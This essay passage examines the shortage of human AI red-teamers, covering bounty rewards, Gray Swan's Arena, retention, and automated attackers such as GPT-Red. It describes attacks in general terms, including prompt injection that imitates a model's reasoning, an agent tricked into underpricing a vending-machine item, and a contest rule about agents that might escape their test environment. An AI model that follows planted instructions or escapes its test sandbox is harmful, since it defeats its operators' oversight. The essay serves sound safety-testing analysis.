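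The headline figure of $172,000 rose much less. OpenAI still caps the base reward for the most exceptional flaws at $100,000, and bonuses make up the rest. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that OpenAI had earlier raised that cap from $20,000. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* says that the full amount is an illustration and that OpenAI hasn't yet paid it to anyone.

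The change matters more for less exceptional flaws. In another of OpenAI's examples, which Clubic also reports, a researcher would earn $51,577 with bonuses, up from $6,500, for finding a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. Suppose she has a 2% chance of finding such a flaw in 40 hours. Her expected return has risen from $130, or about $3 an hour, to about $1,030, or $26 an hour. At equal odds, looking for this flaw used to pay about an eighth as much as looking for a universal biology jailbreak, and now pays slightly more.

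The higher pay can draw away only testers who can do both kinds of work. A biologist who joined the bounty because of her expertise is unlikely to start hunting for software flaws, but security researchers who have learned to attack models can choose either kind of work.

The bonuses also give those researchers a reason to stick with software. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI introduced a five-tier loyalty scheme with larger bonuses for researchers in higher tiers. A researcher who spends a month on a biology jailbreak may therefore give up more than that month's software rewards, because she will also climb the tiers more slowly. OpenAI could reduce this effect by counting safeguard findings towards the same tiers.

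The Safety Bug Bounty is probably at greater risk than the biology program of losing testers to conventional security work, because attacking an AI agent takes much more similar skills. The bounty pays at most $7,500, according to Quinn, while a researcher can now earn up to four times as much, before bonuses, for finding a critical flaw in OpenAI's products. Unless OpenAI has raised the safety rewards too, a researcher who can do both kinds of work has a good financial reason to choose conventional security.

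## Whether public programs enlarge the pool of testers

Higher rewards mostly move existing testers from one program to another. The total grows only if more people learn the work, and Parsons claims that many do so in public programs. In his account, someone enters a contest or an open bounty, practises on real models, finds out which attempts worked, builds a record that an organiser can check, and then moves into a private program or a job.

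A public program can also find a good tester it didn't train, as the original Arena seems to have done with the Melbourne lawyer. Finding such people helps an organiser fill a private program, but it doesn't increase the number of people who can do the work. Training does increase that number, even when the trainee already has related skills, as when a security engineer learns to attack AI models.

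### The Arena's training route

Gray Swan has built an unusually complete version of this route. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* describes a free weekly practice program that began in June 2025. Every Wednesday, entrants got four new tasks, such as jailbreaking a chatbot or hijacking an agent, and could try each one on several models. The platform scored their attempts immediately. Each task they attempted added a skill label to their public profile, and each success added ten points to their score in a global ranking.

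The relaunched Arena, which opened on 20 October 2026, offers newcomers what Fredrikson called "a more gradual almost educational path". Kahn reports that its beginner challenges run even when there is no major contest. Entrants can earn training certificates to show their skills, and the best may be invited to do paid testing.

Gray Swan's press release, listed in its *Latest News*, presented the new Arena platform's first big contest, with $300,000 in prizes, as a challenge to "Find the Next Generation of AI Red Teamers". A prize contest probably does find skilled testers rather than train new ones, because it rewards whoever is already best. If the Arena trains people, it will mostly do so through the beginner challenges.

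A record's value to a newcomer depends on what it measures. If she earns a skill label for an attempt, an employer learns only that she tried. Under the 2025 rules, breaking a weak model earned as many points as breaking a strong one, even though attacks on weak models often fail on strong ones. An organiser choosing people for a biology bounty would learn more from a list of the strong models each applicant has broken and how many attempts she needed.

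### How far entrants get

There is decent evidence that contests attract beginners. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) gives the backgrounds of 41 people in a capture-the-flag contest, where players solve hacking puzzles to find hidden pieces of text. Seventeen had never entered one before, 19 had entered one to four, and five had entered more. Few players may have had more experience because most were undergraduates, who may not have had time to enter many contests, or because people tend to stop after a few.

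It is harder to tell whether entrants improve. The success rate in Dziemian and colleagues' 464-person contest stayed roughly constant, which suggests that few entrants were improving quickly. But the main part of the contest lasted only two weeks, new scenarios arrived partway through, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. Success against some models rose for a while, and the researchers think people may have found an effective attack and reused it.

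A few entrants have said they learned something from taking part. Microsoft ran a public prompt injection contest partly to educate people and give them a safe place to try it. In Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail Inject* (2025), the third-prize winner, Tsun-Han Chiang, says he learned a lot from reading about the defences and analysing the results of his attacks. However, he was not a beginner, since he already worked on training language models.

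Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* profiles another entrant with relevant experience, Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard. He began jailbreaking models for fun, took on more than 1,000 Arena challenges in almost a year, and earned $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. He probably learned a lot about AI models from the practice, but he already had a security engineer's habits when he started.

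Ayla Croft entered a contest in 2024 and wrote about it in *Gray Swan AI*. Croft describes models whose answers the company's filters blacked out before they could count as a win, and reports learning a lot from comparing the models about how training affects their resistance. Croft later wrote guides for Gray Swan's blog and co-authored *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Supporters of public programs hope for this kind of progress, but this is one case, and it doesn't show how much Croft could already do in 2024.

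Contests may also teach less now that entrants can get help from AI. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports interviews with people involved in hacking contests. One player argued that if a contest rewards only the answer, people will take the quickest route to it and learn less. Hani, who designs challenges, saw a widening gap between juniors who rely on AI and seniors who learned without it. Some senior players had told organisers that they wouldn't compete unless AI was banned. Hani thought organisers could compromise by forbidding AI for most of a contest and allowing it in a short, monitored final phase worth fewer points.

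Hani was still fairly relaxed about AI and compared banning it to banning calculators. His view may suit safeguard testing better than older kinds of hacking, because getting one model to help attack another is a useful skill. Gray Swan's 2025 practice rules let entrants use AI to write jailbreaks but required them to send every message by hand. The relaunched Arena requires a person to direct each agent. Under both sets of rules, an entrant could still pass on a model's suggestions without understanding why they work.

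The last step is a job or a place in a private program. Dziemian announced that winners of the 2024 contest would get priority consideration for jobs and internships at Gray Swan. In *Machine-in-the-Middle*, the page for a $100,000 contest, Gray Swan says it will consider top performers for work under NDA. Neither offer guarantees work, but McDermott wrote in *Proving Ground* in June 2025 that Gray Swan had connected "dozens of participants to contracts and jobs".

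If "dozens" meant sixty, that would be 0.4% of a community of 15,000. Gray Swan hasn't said how many of them were beginners when they joined or how many still do the work. Published contest results include the numbers of entrants and successful attacks but don't track participants from one year to the next. Anthropic's public demonstration, for instance, identified four people who could pass every level but didn't show where they had learned to do it.

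Gray Swan could find out fairly cheaply whether its Arena trains testers or mainly discovers people who already have talent. It could give new members a short test on a model they hadn't seen, offer the beginner challenges to a random half of them at first, and test everyone again after three months on another unfamiliar model. If the group offered the challenges improved more, the challenges would be training people. If a few people did very well on the first test and hardly anyone improved, the Arena would mainly be discovering talent.

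### How bug hunters learn and why they stop

Researchers know more about people who look for ordinary software flaws. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, asked 56 bug hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. They then gave each factor a score, π, using a model in which the chance that a hunter prefers factor j to factor k is

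π_j / (π_j + π_k)

Among the benefits of bug hunting, money scored highest at 0.191, followed by learning at 0.170 and enjoyment at 0.140. Reputation scored only 0.048. By these scores, a hunter would prefer learning to money about 47% of the time and learning to reputation 78% of the time. If safeguard testers are similar, a leaderboard alone will do much less to keep them than a program that teaches them something.

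Bug bounty hunters mostly learn from one another. Eighteen of the 24 interviewees mentioned reading others' published reports, and nine said the reports showed them how the finder had approached the problem. Among the features of bug bounty platforms, access to published reports scored 0.137 and the platforms' own teaching materials scored 0.047. A good library of explained attacks might therefore teach more than beginner challenges.

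Safeguard testing has few such libraries. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 successful attacks from their contest, all against a Qwen model, and chose ones that had failed on every closed model they tried. This was a sensible precaution, but it means beginners can study only attacks that don't work on the hardest targets. Proving Ground's rules required entrants to keep their jailbreaks private until 30 days after an event. Unlike a permanent NDA, a delay like that lets beginners eventually learn from the attacks.

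Slow or missing replies were the hunters' biggest complaint, followed by disagreements over how serious a bug was and how much to pay for it. Akgul and colleagues asked separately why people left programs, but merged those answers with the general complaints because the two lists overlapped so much. The ratings therefore show what annoys hunters most, which may not be what makes them quit. Still, an organiser that opens a program without enough staff to answer reports will probably lose people it could have trained.

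Nine interviewees said program managers don't take hunters seriously until they have a reputation, which hunters usually earn by getting reports accepted. Two said bug hunting is harder to enter than it looks, and that they had spent years building their skills before they could take part effectively. Fredrikson may still be right that people can learn to attack AI without years of experience, because a newcomer can practise on a chatbot without first learning how a large piece of software works.

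The study's researchers acknowledge that they could reach people who were hunting bugs, many of whom they found through published reports, but not people who had wanted to start and failed. The praise for the learning therefore came only from hunters for whom it had worked.

### GitHub's two tiers

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform where programmers store and share code, has redesigned its bug bounty so that a public program is meant to supply researchers to a private one. Since 27 July 2026, the bounty has had a public tier, which GitHub describes as a "feeder", and a permanent invitation-only tier called the VIP program. VIP researchers get higher pay, faster replies and closer contact with GitHub's engineers. The bounty covers ordinary software flaws, so it offers only an analogy to safeguard testing.

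TechRadar's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* gives the earlier pay ranges, which the new rates replace:

| Severity of flaw | Earlier range | Public tier | VIP tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $500–$1,000 | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000–$5,000 | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000–$20,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000–$30,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

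GitHub now pays public researchers the bottom of its old range for most flaws, and less than that for low-severity ones. But they can also reach the VIP tier sooner, by finding one critical flaw, two high, four medium or seven low. Under an older rule, GitHub invited only people who had earned at least $20,000 from the program and had sent at least two reports in the previous two years. A newcomer can now qualify after earning $8,000 from four medium flaws, or $1,750 from seven low ones.

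Whether the lower pay weakens the public program as a feeder depends on how serious the flaws are that newcomers find. Suppose GitHub used to pay the middle of each range and now promotes people as soon as they qualify. Someone who finds only medium flaws will have earned less in total than under the old rates through her fifth flaw, but more from the sixth onwards, because she gets the VIP rate after the fourth. Someone who finds only minor flaws doesn't catch up until her 21st. The new rates are hardest on people who find minor flaws, as many beginners probably do.

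Some of Akgul and colleagues' interviewees chose programs based on the payments for low and medium flaws, because they didn't expect to find a critical one. Such hunters may go elsewhere. But another hunter looked for programs that paid nothing, because flaws were easier to find there. If many learners think this way, GitHub could keep them with quick, useful replies. The money GitHub moved to the VIP tier also gives them more to work towards.

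GitHub has also limited how many reports newcomers can send, to reduce the careless and AI-generated reports that were adding to a growing queue. A researcher whose record on HackerOne falls below a set standard can now send at most four reports while building a better record. GitHub says this gives a newcomer with a genuine finding enough chances to show their skill.

Four reports may be enough for a skilled tester, but they leave little room for learning by trial and error. If a newcomer's bug reports succeeded as often as the attacks submitted in Dziemian and colleagues' contest (13%), she would have a 43% chance (1 − 0.87⁴) of getting at least one of four accepted. A safeguard bounty could allow more attempts by letting newcomers test their prompts against an automatic check first and counting only the reports that reach a person.

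GitHub's new tiers are only a few months old, and GitHub hasn't said how many researchers have moved up. Even a high promotion rate wouldn't show whether the researchers learned their skills in the public tier or already had them from another company's bounty program.

### How the pool grows or shrinks

Public programs enlarge the pool only if they add more testers than leave. In a hypothetical example, there are 200 qualified testers, and 15% of them leave each year. Public programs attract 5,000 entrants a year, of whom 1%, or 50, become qualified. The pool then grows from 200 to 220 after one year, 237 after two and 251 after three.

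Growth slows because a larger pool loses more people each year. With 50 new testers a year and 15% of the pool leaving, departures equal arrivals at about 333 testers (50 ÷ 0.15), and the pool levels off. If only 0.6% of entrants become qualified, the 30 new testers replace the 30 who leave, and the pool stays at 200. With no new testers, it falls to 170 after one year and about 145 after two.

These figures are correct only if all fifty people learned the skill in the programs. If half of them could already find serious bypasses, they were already in the pool, unknown to organisers, and the programs trained only 25. The pool would then shrink to 195 in the first year and eventually to about 167. Organisers would still be adding fifty names a year to their lists, so the shortage would seem to be easing until they had found everyone who already had the skill.

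Five thousand entrants is also more than twice the turnout of the largest early Arena contest, which drew almost 2,000 people. If 1% of those 2,000 became qualified testers, one such contest a year would add about twenty, enough to sustain a pool of 133.

The departure rate matters just as much, and nobody has measured it for safeguard testers. Akgul and colleagues' survey allows a very rough guess for bug hunters. Of the 155 people who gave their experience, 58% had been hunting for two years or less. If the field had stayed the same size, with equal numbers joining each year, about 25% would have left annually. The true rate was probably lower, because a growing field has many newcomers even if few people leave. At 25%, the fifty new testers in the example would be just enough to keep the pool at 200.

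Keeping testers can be cheaper than training new ones. Cutting the departure rate from 15% to 10% would retain ten more people in the first year, the same number that 1,000 extra entrants would add. Paying someone to answer reports promptly would probably cost a company much less than attracting and teaching a thousand beginners. Retention would matter even more if Fredrikson is right that the pool of capable and willing people has been shrinking.

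### Who pays for the training

A developer that trains testers may lose them to a rival, because jailbreaking skills carry over between companies' models. GitHub faces less of this risk, because its researchers learn a lot about GitHub's own products, and that knowledge is less useful elsewhere.

Suppose a training program costs $300,000 and produces fifty new testers, each of whom does work worth $20,000 more than she is paid. If six developers share that benefit equally, each gets about $167,000 of the $1 million total. A developer that paid for the whole program would lose about $133,000, so none would fund it alone, even though the six together would gain $700,000.

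Developers can solve this by sharing the cost. If all six split it equally, each pays $50,000 and comes out about $117,000 ahead. Not all of them have to join, since even two sponsors paying $150,000 each would make a small gain. But each developer does best when others pay the whole cost, so each has a reason not to contribute. OpenAI, for example, was not among the four sponsors of the Arena's October contest, but it could still hire or invite anyone who learned from the contest.

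Sponsors also get attack data that non-sponsors may not. After the 464-person contest, which Anthropic had proposed, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and gave the British and American government institutes the full set. NIST describes such contests as a way to assess how secure AI systems are, which they can do without training anyone. A sponsor may likewise think the attacks alone are worth the money, in which case any training comes at no extra cost.

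Governments can help for a similar reason. They want systems to be safe whichever company builds them, so they lose little when a tester moves to a different developer. Gray Swan (2025) announced that the UK's AISI supported the spring 2025 contest and that its American counterpart joined as a co-judge.

Gray Swan gains from training people even if they later work for someone else. According to Forbes, it uses the attacks that people try in the Arena to improve the security products it sells, so every contestant is useful to it from the start. That makes it better suited to beginners than a developer's own bounty, but it also gives the company a reason to value people who produce many attacks over people who are learning to write a careful report.

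Some companies pay for public contests on their own. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) promised that "anyone who can type" could play in the company's $100,000 contest. The contest advertises CrowdStrike's expertise to potential customers, so the company can benefit even if it never hires a player. A contest designed for publicity may be a good introduction to the subject, but its sponsor has little reason to keep teaching people once the attention fades.

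Learners can also pay for themselves or ask their employers to. OffSec's *Introducing OSAI* (2026) advertises a course in attacking AI systems that ends with a 24-hour practical exam. When learners pay for themselves, no employer loses money it spent on training if a rival hires them. Passing the exam could also give newcomers a track record without their having to win a contest. But a paid course will mainly attract people who already plan a career in security. The Melbourne lawyer would probably not have bought one before he knew he was good at attacking AI systems.

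## Whether automated testing eases the shortage

A developer that could automate its testing would need to recruit and train fewer people. How much this would ease the shortage depends on whether the software replaces human testers, makes each of them faster, or lets a beginner do work that used to require an expert.

Suppose a developer wants 2,000 hours of skilled testing a year and each qualified tester can spare 100 hours. The developer needs twenty testers. If software takes over 60% of the work, the developer needs eight. If software makes every tester twice as fast, the developer needs ten, though it might keep all twenty and get twice as much testing. Software that raises beginners to an expert's level adds people who can do the work, without reducing the amount of work. If it made 5% of 1,000 enthusiasts good enough, the developer would have fifty more people to choose from.

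Testing software that helps beginners find bypasses will help attackers as well as testers, so a developer may need more testing than before. A developer can avoid this by keeping its software to itself, but then the software won't ease the shortage for anyone else.

### Comparisons of people and software

In 2025, a crowd of people could still beat automated testing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 29 prompt injection scenarios. The people came from an online contest with over 500 participants. The software used a language model to write variations on earlier attacks, scored the results and developed the most promising ones, with up to 800 tries per scenario. It succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while at least one person succeeded in each scenario.

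The software did better against individuals than against the whole crowd. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the software, and the other two did worse than the software. The comparison with the crowd was also somewhat unfair, because many people tried each scenario and the software had only one run. Nasr and colleagues think that several independent runs would have helped it a lot. But they noticed no completely new strategy among its attacks, and a developer who replaced the crowd with this software would have missed nine weaknesses that people found.

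Some testers already use software to work faster. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,674 users of Crucible, a free website where people solve puzzles such as getting a language model to reveal a secret. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Those who automated everything did better (76.9%) than those who mixed the two methods (63.1%).

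These figures probably overstate how much automation would help an average tester, because people who can automate an attack may be better testers anyway. Many users of mixed methods may have turned to automation only after failing by hand, on puzzles that were harder for them, so their lower figure doesn't mean that working by hand is harmful. Much of the software's advantage came from making more attempts. Automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts, compared with eight for manual ones. One automated attack worked on the 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up.

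People were quicker when they succeeded, taking a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated solutions. But Mulla and colleagues, who work for Dreadnode, the organisation behind Crucible, point out that people don't bother to automate a puzzle they can solve in a couple of minutes.

OpenAI reported a much larger advantage for software in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained a model to attack other models. In each round of training, the attacking model gets a harmful goal and one place to plant its text, such as an email or a web page. It can test drafts on the defending model before submitting a final attack. OpenAI rewards the attacker for succeeding and the defender for resisting while still finishing its original task, so each has to improve as the other does.

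The company then ran GPT-Red on a copy of Dziemian and colleagues' 464-person contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the software succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. The paper calls its measure an average success rate, so the 13% probably reflects how often people's attacks worked, not how many scenarios at least one entrant beat. Most individual attempts also failed in Nasr and colleagues' contest, but the entrants together beat every scenario. GPT-Red's tools can also show it the probabilities the target gave to its words, which a contestant wouldn't normally see. The averages don't show whether people succeeded in any of the scenarios where GPT-Red failed.

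OpenAI doesn't let outsiders use GPT-Red, so other developers may care more about the results for GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human contestants when it wrote a single attack, and did considerably better when it could practise on the target first.

GPT-Red was expensive to create because training it took roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning stage (training by reward) of a recent GPT-5 model. Using an existing model can be far cheaper. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* examines a hacking contest in which the best AI agent scored enough to place second among the top ten human teams, for $96.32 in fees. Gray Swan reports that in a study it conducted with Stanford, agents outperformed most professionals at breaking into real networks, at a fraction of the cost. Both results concern conventional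 hacking rather than safeguards. In the contest, people and agents often struggled with different puzzles, which is a reason to use both.

Software can find bypasses in the latest models as well. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that an automated campaign got 620 harmful answers from Claude Fable 5 without a human expert, though this count can't show whether people would have found more.

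### The case that human scarcity will matter less

Developers can use each new model to build a better automated attacker, while human testers improve only with practice. OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and expects to build stronger versions from later models. It used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then reran the human attacks from Dziemian and colleagues' contest on the new model. None worked, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success.

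Software is also easier to manage than human testers, because a developer can run it overnight on an unreleased model without negotiating an NDA or worrying about a tester's other job. OpenAI argues that human testing takes too long to design and run, and that people can't produce enough varied attacks to train a model on. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) adds that people can be inconsistent and can overlook some kinds of attack.

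If this continues, a developer could need people mainly for the testing its software can't do. A shortage of testers would then matter much less, even if the number of qualified people never grew.

But GPT-5.6's success against old attacks doesn't show that whoever wrote them would fail with new ones. The same applies to the results with GPT-Red. On the copied contest, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks worked on GPT-5.6, which had trained on attacks like them. The remaining weaknesses are mostly ones that GPT-Red is bad at finding. To find those, OpenAI needs a different kind of attacker, which could be a person or another piece of software.

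### What people still do

People still have to decide what to test. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* argues that automation can't determine which flaws testers should look for, and that tools built around prompts cover only some kinds of attack. GPT-Red, for example, tricked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office into offering an item worth over $100 for 50 cents, but a person had to think of that goal and give GPT-Red a simulation to practise in. This work probably won't employ many people, since one person can choose the targets for thousands of automated attacks.

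Automated testing could require more people to judge the results, depending on the kind of safeguard. In a prompt injection test, a program can check whether the agent sent the email or deleted the file. It's much harder to check automatically whether an answer would help someone build a weapon. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the detector marked many attempts to obtain malware as failures when they had in fact produced code. The paper also suggests that anyone but a security expert would have trouble telling how dangerous one of the outputs was.

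Automated testing has therefore progressed most where success is easy to check. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks for forbidden content, attacks over several turns of conversation, and attacks that use images. OpenAI doubled its reward for universal biology jailbreaks six days before it announced GPT-Red, so it evidently still wanted people to look for them. Automated testing also relies less on specialist knowledge so far. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) finds that instructions for human testers tend to draw on their subject expertise, whereas instructions for agents tend to target harm in general.

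People may also be better at inventing attacks. In his article on safeguard programs, Parsons predicts that "creative humans will continue to be an important element" of this testing, but he doesn't compare them with software, and Intigriti sells access to such people. NIST, which doesn't sell such access, gives a better reason to keep using people: real attackers constantly look for new methods and adapt them to each target, and contests between people and models come closer to that.

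OpenAI has the opposite interest, because it wants customers to trust a model it trained with GPT-Red. Yet it says it will keep using human and outside testers, and Wallace and colleagues note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red hasn't tried. Ticong reports that OpenAI is also planning an AI-powered security sprint with outside researchers, which suggests it sees automated and human testing as working together.

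Software, like people, can sometimes be creative. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of prompt injection that was new to OpenAI, in which the planted text imitates the target's own reasoning. Other researchers discovered it independently at about the same time. One discovery doesn't show that software can keep finding new kinds of attack, but a developer shouldn't assume it can't when planning.

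Automation could even make human expertise scarcer. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that automation may limit opportunities to strengthen the human side of red teaming, and argues that software should complement people's judgment. If software finds all the easy bypasses, beginners will have fewer chances to practise and build the record that private programs ask for. Developers would then have fewer new testers for the difficult work that remains.

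Contest organisers can protect some of that practice through their rules. Gray Swan used to ban automated tools, scripts and bots from its Arena and made contestants write every attack themselves. In the relaunched Arena, Kahn reports, a human participant must direct each agent being tested, and anyone who ignores an agent that is doing things it shouldn't is barred from this and future contests. The new rule seems mainly about safety, since an unattended agent could do real damage if it escaped the test environment. Gray Swan also monitors the agents for signs of escape.

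The rule limits how much testing one contestant can do at once, because each agent needs somebody's attention. It isn't evidence that people find better attacks.

### From finding bypasses to checking them

Software that finds bypasses faster creates more work for the people who check them. Suppose testers take 80 hours to find ten possible bypasses, staff take another 20 hours to check them, and software then makes the finding ten times faster. If the developer still wants only ten, the total falls from 100 hours to 28, of which checking takes 20. If the testers keep working for 80 hours, they find a hundred possible bypasses, which take staff 200 hours to check.

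Software bounties already have this problem. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* reports that the security company has paid for 1,343 flaws out of 7,091 submissions, or about 19%, since opening its public bounty in 2017. Its staff have therefore always spent a lot of time on reports that earned nothing, and Sophos says AI has made this much worse across the industry. One report was so vivid that Sophos engineers spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce the flaw before finding that it was made up. Daniel Stenberg, who runs the bounty for the software tool cURL, ended its cash rewards in January 2026 out of frustration with such reports, and GitHub has limited how many reports a newcomer can send.

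Valid reports also add to the workload. Michael Skelton of Bugcrowd told Sophos that skilled researchers now find one way around a system's access controls, then use AI to look for the same flaw throughout a customer's systems. Flaws that used to take years to find can turn up within hours or days. Turning away careless reporters won't reduce this work, because the flaws are real and somebody has to fix them.

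Made-up reports should be easier for safeguard programs to reject, since rerunning a prompt is quick. Sophos wants to check software reports in a similar way, by automatically replaying each reported attack on a clean copy of the product. It also suggests using another security specialist's half-joking idea of planting fake flaws that no honest researcher would report, to expose anyone who claims to have found one.

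The harder cases are prompts that do get an answer. Good software might give a beginner an expert's ability to get past the safeguard, but not the knowledge to tell which answers are dangerous and which are fluent nonsense. If he sent in fifty answers about pathogens, a biologist at the company would have to check each one.

Some evidence from safeguard testing suggests that people still have to check the results. The automatic scoring in Nasr and colleagues' contest sometimes failed, so the organisers used human judges when contestants appealed. They also checked the successful automated attacks by hand, in case the software had merely exploited a weakness in the scoring. This shows that checking takes skilled work, but not that machine-written reports are overwhelming the people who do it. The evidence for that comes from software bounties.

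A developer short of reviewers could pay some of its best testers to check reports, since many of them will know how to reproduce an attack and spot a weak one, but they would then have less time to look for bypasses themselves. For biology, the developer would still need specialists, and better attacking software doesn't increase their number.
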